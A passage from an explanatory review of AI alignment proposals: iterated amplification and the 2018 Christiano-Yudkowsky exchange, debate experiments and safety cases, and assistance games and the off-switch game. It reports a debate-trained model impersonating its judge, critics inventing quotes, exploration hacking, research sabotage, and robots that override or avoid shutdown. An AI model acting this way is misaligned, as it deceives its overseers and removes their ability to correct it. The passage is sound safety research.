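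A stronger overseer with more helpers makes the inductive argument more convincing, but it has to review fewer actions to keep costs down. Otherwise, the procedure might work in principle but make an aligned model too expensive to train. Christiano limited the task by trying to match only certain kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. He thought these were the most likely form of powerful AI in the near future and especially hard to align.

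### How small risks compound

The inductive argument is demanding because every round must preserve alignment. Suppose each round has a 0.99 chance of doing so, given that all the earlier rounds did. The chance that alignment survives fifty rounds is then 0.99^50, or about 0.61. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the risk in a round.

| Chance that one round preserves alignment | 10 rounds | 50 rounds | 100 rounds |
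|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which they probably aren't. Much of the uncertainty is about questions that affect every round, such as whether corrigibility is learnable. At the extreme, there might be a 0.99 chance that the method works in every round and a 0.01 chance that it fails in every round, so the chance of success after fifty rounds would still be 0.99. But later rounds involve more capable models, so they could also be riskier than earlier ones that went well.

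It also assumes that no round ever repairs damage from an earlier one, which contradicts Christiano's picture of the ravine. Suppose each round has a 0.01 chance of making an aligned model misaligned, but a round that starts with a misaligned model has a 0.5 chance of realigning it. After fifty rounds, the chance that the model is aligned is about 0.98. If one in ten failures also destroys corrigibility, so that later rounds can't repair the model, the chance drops to about 0.94. The result then depends mostly on how often a failure is beyond repair, which is why reliability matters so much to the plan.

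The number of rounds depends partly on how the process is described. Christiano expected amplification and distillation to run alongside each other throughout training rather than in fifty separate stages, so the chance assigned to each round has to match how the rounds are counted.

Errors can also compound within a round, because an amplified system relies on many copies. If a task has a thousand essential pieces and a copy has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, at least one will almost certainly be wrong. Christiano proposed giving each piece to several copies and taking a majority vote. With three copies whose errors are independent, the vote on each piece has about a 0.03% chance of being wrong, and the chance of at least one wrong vote in the whole task is about 26%. But voting doesn't help if the same input misleads all three copies, and copies of one model are likely to share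 weaknesses.

### The 2018 exchange

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote up his objections, and Christiano replied in detail. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the plan. His overall objection was that Christiano could answer each difficulty, but only in ways that seemed to make others worse. Yudkowsky could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" for which the whole scheme worked.

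Yudkowsky first argued that a system of aligned parts may not be aligned. Suppose a group of kind people operate a computer by hand, each changing symbols according to a rule. If nobody knows what the program does, their kindness has no effect on the result. Christiano had described amplification as a group of people who each work for one day and consult one another, though none of them sees the whole picture. Yudkowsky asked how workers who knew only arithmetic in the morning, and could learn algebra by the end of the day, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He suspected they could do so only by running a program they didn't understand, and then nothing would make the program share their values.

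Giving each worker a month might have helped, but developers would then struggle to collect enough training examples. Yudkowsky found the same kind of conflict in how exactly the model had to imitate people. Exact imitation excited him because a perfect copy of a good person would be just as good as the person. But a machine that could imitate a human perfectly would need all of the human's abilities in addition to its own, so it would probably be superintelligent already, and somebody would have to align it first. A looser imitation needs a less powerful machine, but it may lose the person's good character.

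Yudkowsky worried especially about what a loose imitation might add. He imagined asking an AI for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Checking that the program solves them is easy, but checking that it doesn't also make the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals is much harder. One idea he had heard from Christiano was to train a million different predictors, so that at least one would be honest, and compare their answers. That would take about a million times as much computation.

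He then listed what he would have to believe, all at once, before he took a practical interest in the scheme:

- Developers can build AIs powerful enough to learn these imitations before some other AI ends the world.
- Imperfect imitations, and imitations of groups of imitations, keep the goodness of the original people.
- Together they are capable enough to do something that makes the world safe, and the alignment of the parts carries over to the whole.
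- Developers can either trust a single powerful AI to imitate people faithfully or get trustworthy imitations out of many untrusted AIs. The second route would have to work with perhaps a hundred reliable people and a slowdown closer to twentyfold than a millionfold.

Yudkowsky asked why developers who could trust a powerful AI to imitate people would not use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. He concluded that iterated amplification needed an aligned superintelligence before it could start.

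Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts automatically make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever will win approval. He wanted to build weak agents free of harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat the process. The agents could then be poor imitations that made mistakes everywhere. Mistakes would reduce their capability but not their alignment, and amplification would have to make up for the lost capability.

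He agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. Informed oversight would deal with hidden side effects like the phone signals, and reliability techniques would deal with rare malign failures. He had since become pessimistic about the million predictors, which were one of several suggestions he had made when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could possibly solve the problem. He thought the disagreement over the workers who knew only arithmetic was about whether people can decompose difficult thinking, and he proposed to settle it by experiment.

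Christiano said he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible. Both would also need amplification to work and the induction to hold. He was stricter about slowdown than Yudkowsky, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

Christiano also argued that rival approaches faced the same difficulties. Yudkowsky's institute studied the mathematical foundations of rational agents, including decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty. Christiano didn't expect that work to show how to stop a trained model from developing harmful goals of its own, and he described it as procrastinating on the main problem. He favored working on that problem directly because this had hardly been tried, he felt he was making steady progress, and working on a concrete plan would at least show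 which philosophical questions mattered.

This is a good reason to work on iterated amplification rather than something else, but it doesn't make the plan more likely to succeed. If every approach needs reliability and reliability is impossible, they all fail. Christiano's answer about optimisation pressures meets Yudkowsky's objection better, because it removes the need for exact imitation and, with it, the worst of the conflicts. But the plan then depends mostly on informed oversight and reliability, and Christiano had no working method for either. He hadn't produced a consistent version of the plan, though Yudkowsky hadn't shown that one was impossible.

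The two men agreed more about the value of the research than about the plan. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate. Yudkowsky thought the idea of trustworthy imitation might one day be vital, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

### A prize for showing that the approach was doomed

Eight days before Yudkowsky wrote up his objections, Christiano had offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he explained that he already knew about plenty of possible problems. He wanted arguments that a problem had no solution, ideally ones that tried the natural fixes and showed why they all failed. He listed six "interlocking obstacles" that he thought might be fatal:

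- Some important thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person and also impossible to decompose safely.
- Amplification may leave the fundamental problems that Yudkowsky's institute studied unsolved, and work only after people understand thinking much better.
- Amplification may magnify some errors, or some harmful optimisation, in ways that are hard to control.
- Corrigibility may be incoherent, too hard to learn, too fragile, or unable to survive amplification.
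- It may be impossible to guarantee safety in the worst case.
- Informed oversight may be impossible even if amplification works well.

Christiano paid Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, $5,000 for a post and discussion about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Eric Langlois received $3,000 for an argument about security, and Saunders received $2,000 for explaining a design constraint that he expected would make people less optimistic. All three concern how much information each copy in the amplified system should see.

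Christiano worried that some inputs, such as a clever but misleading argument, could corrupt a copy and then spread to the others. He proposed showing each copy so little that developers could check every input it might receive. Saunders reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10^30 probably wouldn't. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10^8 inputs would cover every two-word phrase, and 10^30 would cover every seven-word phrase.

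A person who sees only two words at a time can't use much common sense. Wei Dai pointed out that people rely on knowledge they can apply when they see a whole task but can't fully explain or break into pieces. If helpfulness depends on this knowledge, people who see only small pieces of a task can't apply it. Saunders noted that developers could replace a person under such tight limits with a table listing the person's response to every input. The model would then learn from reasoning that people had already made explicit, including reasoning about difficult philosophical questions, rather than learn to think as people do.

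Christiano thought small pieces could still support complicated judgements. He had tried a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows, and a judge who can look at only one pixel picks the winner. One player might say the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and support this with simpler claims about lines and angles until the dispute comes down to a single pixel. After three rounds, he believed the honest player could win quite easily.

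Langlois argued that small pieces might not even provide security. The copies pass messages to one another, and such a system can easily become able to run any program. An attacker can then put a harmful program in the input, and the system will run it even though no single copy has been corrupted. Langlois pointed out that ordinary software often gains this ability by accident. Hackers already exploit it by stringing together fragments of a program's own code. Saunders added that developers might have to accept the risk and hope that harmful inputs are rare, but that copies with a narrow view would find them harder to notice.

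The prize-winning arguments turned Yudkowsky's general complaint into a specific trade-off. Copies that see a lot of information can use human judgement, but one bad input may spread through the system. Showing each copy very little makes it easier to protect, but the system may then lose the knowledge that made it capable and corrigible. Some amount of information might avoid both problems, and none of the winners proved otherwise. Christiano found the criticism useful and continued with the approach.

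Saunders warned that people could overestimate the approach by mixing up the two versions. They might find it plausible because they imagined the version where each person sees plenty of information, then become more confident because Christiano believed it could work, although he thought the version with small pieces was the most likely to succeed. Saunders also thought that if people couldn't divide difficult tasks even with plenty of information, the version with small pieces would fail too. Researchers could therefore test whether people can divide such tasks, which both versions assume, by giving them ordinary amounts of text and a few minutes each.

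## What have experiments on decomposition and debate shown?

Amplification and debate (in which two models argue before a judge) both assume that a weak judge can reach sound answers to hard questions through small steps it can check. Researchers have been testing this assumption since 2018, first on puzzles that a computer can split up perfectly and later with novels, human judges and competing language models.

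### Puzzles and novels

The five puzzles in the 2018 amplification experiments all had exact answers. In one, the model received a rule that maps each number from 1 to 64 to another, and had to work out where a number ends up after up to 64 applications of the rule. A natural way to split this problem is to ask where the number is after 32 applications, then apply the rule 32 more times from there. In another puzzle, the model had to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links.

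Christiano and colleagues found that amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question and combine the results, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. A hand-written algorithm supplied the examples in these experiments, but people would have to supply them in a real application, so needing fewer is encouraging. The experiments also showed that a model can learn steadily from its own earlier answers without an outside score.

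Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, moved on to a task people actually do. A simple program cut a novel into chunks, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. At every level, people wrote sample summaries or chose the better of two, without needing to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting feedback on whole books directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

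The method worked on books of hundreds of thousands of words, but its summaries matched human quality for only about 5% of books. They usually included important events but often left out important details or missed the broader context. A passage late in a novel may make little sense to someone who hasn't read the beginning, so the researchers also gave the model its summaries of earlier passages. Errors in lower-level summaries also carried over into higher-level ones, and further training on the lowest level generally improved the summaries one level above.

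Summarizing a book is easy to split up, because cutting the text into chunks takes no insight and each subtask is also a summary. Wu and colleagues left open how many natural tasks people can split up.

### Ought's experiment with human judges

Ought, a research lab, used the name "factored cognition" for its research on whether people who each see a small part of a problem can solve it together. Ought (2020) ran an experiment without any machine learning, in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert backed the claim with simpler subclaims and supported those with quotes. A second expert added quotes to rebut each step.

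Judges who hadn't read the review then saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The main analysis covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones.

| What the judges had to go on | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 82% | 36% | 65% |
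| The claim, subclaims and quotes | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures are inflated because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data. With other cut-offs, accuracy for the claims with subclaims fell to 59% or 55%, while rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. Ought also couldn't show that adding subclaims worked better than using quotes alone. Judges disagreed widely about the same step.

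Some of the mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. The rest of the review made this clear, but no short quote did. In other cases, judges overlooked a leap within a step, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals could contain only quotes.

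Ought later used decomposition in Elicit, an AI research assistant. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, such a system can check whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo and show the user the relevant words. This can help someone who could have read the paper anyway, but it doesn't test whether small steps can lead people to answers far beyond their own ability.

Some people became pessimistic about amplification after Ought's work on factored cognition. The forum post *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* correctly objects that Ought concentrated on subtasks that people could finish quickly, which amplification doesn't require. Ought's judges couldn't ask follow-up questions, and the arguments had at most two levels. The judges' difficulties are stronger evidence against versions of amplification in which each helper sees very little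 than against a version in which each helper has a day to work and a long document.

But a defender who gives helpers more to read after each failure loses some of the protection from harmful inputs that made Christiano prefer small pieces. If the pieces keep growing, each one eventually becomes as hard as the original problem that people couldn't solve. A test would be stronger evidence against amplification if people had plenty of time, text and capable helpers and still did no better than one person working alone.

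### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI agents to compete in front of a human. The agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and the human decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

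*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes what happens when the function calls a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. The judge can check this quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

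Amplification and debate both break a question into a tree of simpler ones. In amplification, independent copies of the model answer the subquestions. In debate, the two debaters choose one branch and follow it down to a claim that the judge can settle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even if an AI reaches its answer through a short computation, a version that a person can check step by step may be too long for the debaters to write out.

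Irving and colleagues proved that perfect debaters could help a judge with modest computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real model has. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript, even for complex problems.

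### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate in 2020 with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For instance, some debaters made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever was convenient. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, which lets an opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate later examined, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

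One kind of cheating survived every change. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call it an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long and neither knows which step contains the error.

Suppose two debaters are asked whether a 617-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two huge primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know the answer. The dishonest one says the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, and neither debater can do that. If the honest debater challenges a true claim, the debate moves away from the error. Otherwise the dishonest debater splits that range again. If the honest debater has an even chance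 of choosing correctly at each split, the chance of doing so ten times in a row is about one in a thousand.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust it. They were more worried that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and that these arguments looked much like honest ones. A dishonest debater can keep adding relevant subclaims that each have about a 50% chance of being true. After enough of them, the debater is either defending something true or has many false assumptions to use in arguing for the wrong answer.

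Honest arguments were often long as well. Two of them had about 30 steps with less than half of each written out. The largest disagreement over any final step was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%. If an argument has 30 necessary steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 74% chance of being right, compared with 29% if each step has a 96% chance. The judge would have to be reliable enough to tell these cases apart from a few steps.

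Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support only arguments that are short enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold despite a few. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by such arguments, and that the problem might limit amplification as well as debate. Larger subtasks might shorten the argument, but they would make each step harder to check.

### Prover-estimator debate

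Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the error. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability looks wrong, marks the probability as too high or too low, and splits the subclaim further. At the last level, a human judges whether the subclaim is true.

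Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The one the prover chooses will probably be true, so the estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides an error the same way at the next level, the estimate there is wrong by about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's error, so hiding the flaw earns very little.

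The main theorem shows that an honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a positive reward against any estimator, however powerful. It also shows that, against a dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the average reward low without using vastly more computation than the prover. This holds even if neither model can find the errors in the prover's argument.

In a suitable argument, the prover can support every step, and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. For that claim, ρ is 4 regardless of the number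 of studies.

An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, because its chance of failure can be as high as the sum of the steps' chances of failure. The protocol loses its advantage over searching the whole tree when ρ is as large as the number of subclaims, so the protocol is least useful for arguments that need every step, such as mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for those. The protocol also rejects correct arguments that aren't stable, which is safe but unhelpful.

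The guarantee has other limits. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The theorem shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs one from the true answers, so nobody can use that procedure on a question whose answer is unknown, and ordinary training might not find the same estimator. The guarantee covers average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong about individual questions.

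The main theorem in an earlier version of the proof contained an error in how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors. Other researchers are still designing protocols within the same mathematical framework, as in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

### A safety case that depends on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent might work for 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and then send back a paper, and the developers would then reset the data centre. The sketch focuses on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

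The developers train the agent through debate and keep training it that way while they use it. Their case for safety requires all four claims in the table.

| Claim | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Training has made the agent good at debate. | The agent may have avoided arguments that would have won, so the rules of the game reveal little about how it will behave. |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest. | Training rewards convincing falsehoods, and more training makes the agent better at producing them. |
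| The agent stays about as honest in use as it was in training. | The agent may start to deceive people after training, so its earlier record no longer shows that it is safe. |
| The setting can tolerate some errors. | One rare failure may cause a disaster even if the agent is honest almost all the time. |

The first claim requires protection against "exploration hacking", in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this but have no reliable method. The second requires human judges without serious systematic biases, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and that step-by-step argument can establish the truths that matter. For example, a researcher's sense of which project is promising may be accurate but hard to defend step by step.

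For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions and on average 0.1% of them, or ten, are harmful. The developers are probably safe if sabotage requires a hundred harmful actions, but not if it requires only one.

The claims also depend on one another. Continued training is supposed to keep the agent honest, but it uses the rewards from debate, so it will reinforce dishonesty if those rewards favour falsehoods. It also corrects many mistakes only after they happen, so it can't provide enough protection where a single mistake would be catastrophic. If the fourth claim is false, the third also loses its support.

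Buhl and colleagues say the argument is "not strong with current techniques". They think the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't operate in settings that tolerate errors, but they hope the approach could cover earlier systems that help with alignment research.

### Debates between language models

Early debate experiments had mixed results that depended on what the judge could see. In 2022, short debates about reading passages didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. When the judge saw the same material as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So part of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting useful evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise see. A superhuman model would also know things its judge doesn't, but a quote from a passage is much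 easier to check than an expert's intuition.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see everything. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the first model defends its solution and no other model responds. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The score weighs success on correct and incorrect solutions equally.

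Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. With only five pairs, these conditions are a plausible explanation, not an established rule. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Removing the replies after the first critique made no measurable difference, which fits poorly with the theory of debate, because the theory relies on opponents narrowing a dispute over many rounds.

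Those models hadn't been trained to win debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress, not to reward the model. When the model simply tried to convince the judge, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing this almost every time by 60% of the way through training.

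Adding a critic stopped most of this. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model rewarded for correct answers. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but accuracy then stayed near it instead of collapsing. This matters for tasks where developers have no answer key and can't tell when to stop training. Replies also helped more here than in Elasky's experiment. When the researchers weakened the judge, it stayed accurate for longer if the first model could answer the critic.

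The critic also learned to cheat. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotes and bluffed about mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers haven't shown that the benefits extend to questions without a clear right answer.

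People may be better judges than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. In the main experiment, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Combining several people's answers by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

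Results for AI judges were inconsistent. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The human result is better evidence for debate, but it is still weak, because guessing would give 50% and people reached only 57.6%. The debaters also had no special training in persuasion. Kenton's critic learned to bluff once bluffing earned a reward, so people might do worse against debaters trained to win.

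## What had to hold together for assistance games?

Amplification and debate both turn a person's judgement into a training signal, so a model that fools the judge earns a high reward. In an assistance game, the machine does well only if the person gets what they want, so fooling them gains it nothing. But the machine has to infer what the person wants from their behaviour.

### The formal game

In the definition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave in 2016, the game has these parts:

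- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ, a set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, encodes what the person wants, and only the person sees it.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players.
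- P0(s0, θ), the prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ. Both players know it.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. They want the pair of strategies with the highest expected value of R0 + γR1 + γ²R2 + …, where Rt is the reward at step t. The robot can't observe the reward, so it learns about θ only by watching what the human does.

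Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who needs paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.51, a person working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that starts with every θ equally likely, and expects people to act as if they were alone, would conclude only that θ is above 0.5. It would make 90 paperclips, for a total value of 46.9 including the person's two. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they care about both equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person loses 0.02 on their own two items but gains about 4 overall. People in an assistance game therefore have a reason to teach, and a robot that assumes they act as if they were alone has the wrong model of them.

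### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, one of the four inventors of the assistance game, proposed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that developers base advanced machines on it. Developers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and almost any fixed objective gives the machine a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Russell's machine would instead try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are. It would treat people's orders, objections and everyday habits as evidence of those preferences. It would also treat a reward function written by a designer as evidence, which is the idea behind a related method, inverse reward design.

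Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, quotes Russell's view that the off switch is "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems". Russell argues that if people can switch a machine off, they may be able to control it in other ways.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action and doesn't know how much the person would value it. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or defer by proposing the action and letting the person either approve it or press the off switch.

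Take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the judge stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational person than by choosing the alternatives, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether its action would be good or bad. The robot gains because the person's choice carries information about what they want. A lightning strike that cut the power would carry no such information, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

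But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly 25% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. With an error rate of e, it is worth 6 − 14e, which is negative when e is more than about 43%. The robot then does better by switching itself off, which is worth 0. A more confident robot behaves differently. The table keeps the payoffs at +10 and −20 and changes only the robot's confidence that the action is good.

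| Confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying | What the robot does instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts at once |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts at once |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% | Acts at once |

Neth describes a similar case in which a robot must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The robot estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking outright is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer misleads the robot more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better. That could easily happen if the robot mishears her, or if she isn't honest with herself about what she wants.

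A robot is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. The danger is that a robot with misplaced confidence will override competent adults too.

Designers could make the robot less confident than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available to it. Even this small game therefore involves a tradeoff between safety and competitiveness.

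### What the whole plan needs

The theorem covers one decision by a robot with an accurate prior. Russell's plan for advanced machines needs five things to be true of the same system:

- The prior includes people's true goals. If it doesn't, no amount of evidence can lead the machine to them, and it will become confident in something else.
- The machine has a correct model of how people's choices reflect their goals. With a wrong model, it draws false conclusions from good evidence and may take a bad habit for a wish.
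- Planning is tractable. If it isn't, developers have to use shortcuts, and results about the best strategy may not apply to them.
- The trained system really solves the game. This is the inner alignment condition that several other proposals share, and if it fails, the machine may pursue something other than the person's reward.
- Deference lasts. If it ends early, people lose the ability to correct the machine while they still need it.

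The fifth condition, that the machine still defers to people, matters much less if the first two hold, because a machine with the right prior and the right model of people will learn what they want. If either is wrong, the machine needs correction, and the main objections to assistance games concern whether it would accept that correction.

### Can behaviour reveal goals?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a machine can't get its model of people from behaviour alone. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which is the process that turns wants into actions, including the person's biases. The machine observes only the behaviour, p(R), and many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want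 to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be very good at losing.

Scientists usually choose between rival explanations of the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. Reversing both the goal and the planner in the true explanation gives another that is about as simple. Some useless explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine, or that they want exactly what they do at every moment and so never make a mistake. The result depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is very short.

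More data can't identify the right explanation of the person's behavior either, because the result holds even for a machine that can already predict everything the person will do. If the machine picks the wrong explanation, it may work to bring about what the person was trying to avoid.

This shows that the designers of an assistance game have to supply part of its model of the person. It doesn't refute assistance games, which have always included such a model. Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing part "normative assumptions" and point out that people must share some, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A common choice is to assume that people usually pick the better option and make random errors, mostly when little is at stake. But real errors are often systematic. If someone forgets the same thing every week, a machine with this model will gradually infer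 that they prefer it that way.

A defender can reply that the model of human behavior only has to be good enough for the AI systems in use at the time, and that psychology can improve alongside AI. That is plausible for an assistant that books hotels. It is less plausible for a machine that offers people choices unlike any they have faced, because nobody has evidence about which of their reactions are mistakes.

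*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that doesn't try to infer the programmer's goal. It learns to write the predictable parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. It therefore doesn't need a model of human error, but it can do only limited work on its own.

### Mistakes that a shutdown button should catch

People most need a shutdown button when something else has gone wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the incentive to defer can disappear in those cases (CIRL is short for the original name of assistance games). In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot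 with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends.

The error coincides with the bad value of θ 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The person can't gain more than 2 in any other case, so the average is negative whatever they do. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects a better result from carrying on than from stopping. It is still uncertain about θ, but it would choose the same action under either value.

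If the designers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. But a robot that can avoid situations where the button works has a reason to do so. Carey found that if the robot got a large reward for shutting down, a robot without the error would shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot stood to lose worked if avoiding the button was slightly worse for the robot, and failed if avoiding it was slightly better.

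Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. He thinks it could fit into an assistance game. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a fixed set of reward terms to guarantee deference in a one-step off-switch game. One term penalises moves that permanently remove future options. In both approaches, deference is a component that designers have to build, whereas Russell hoped it would come from uncertainty.

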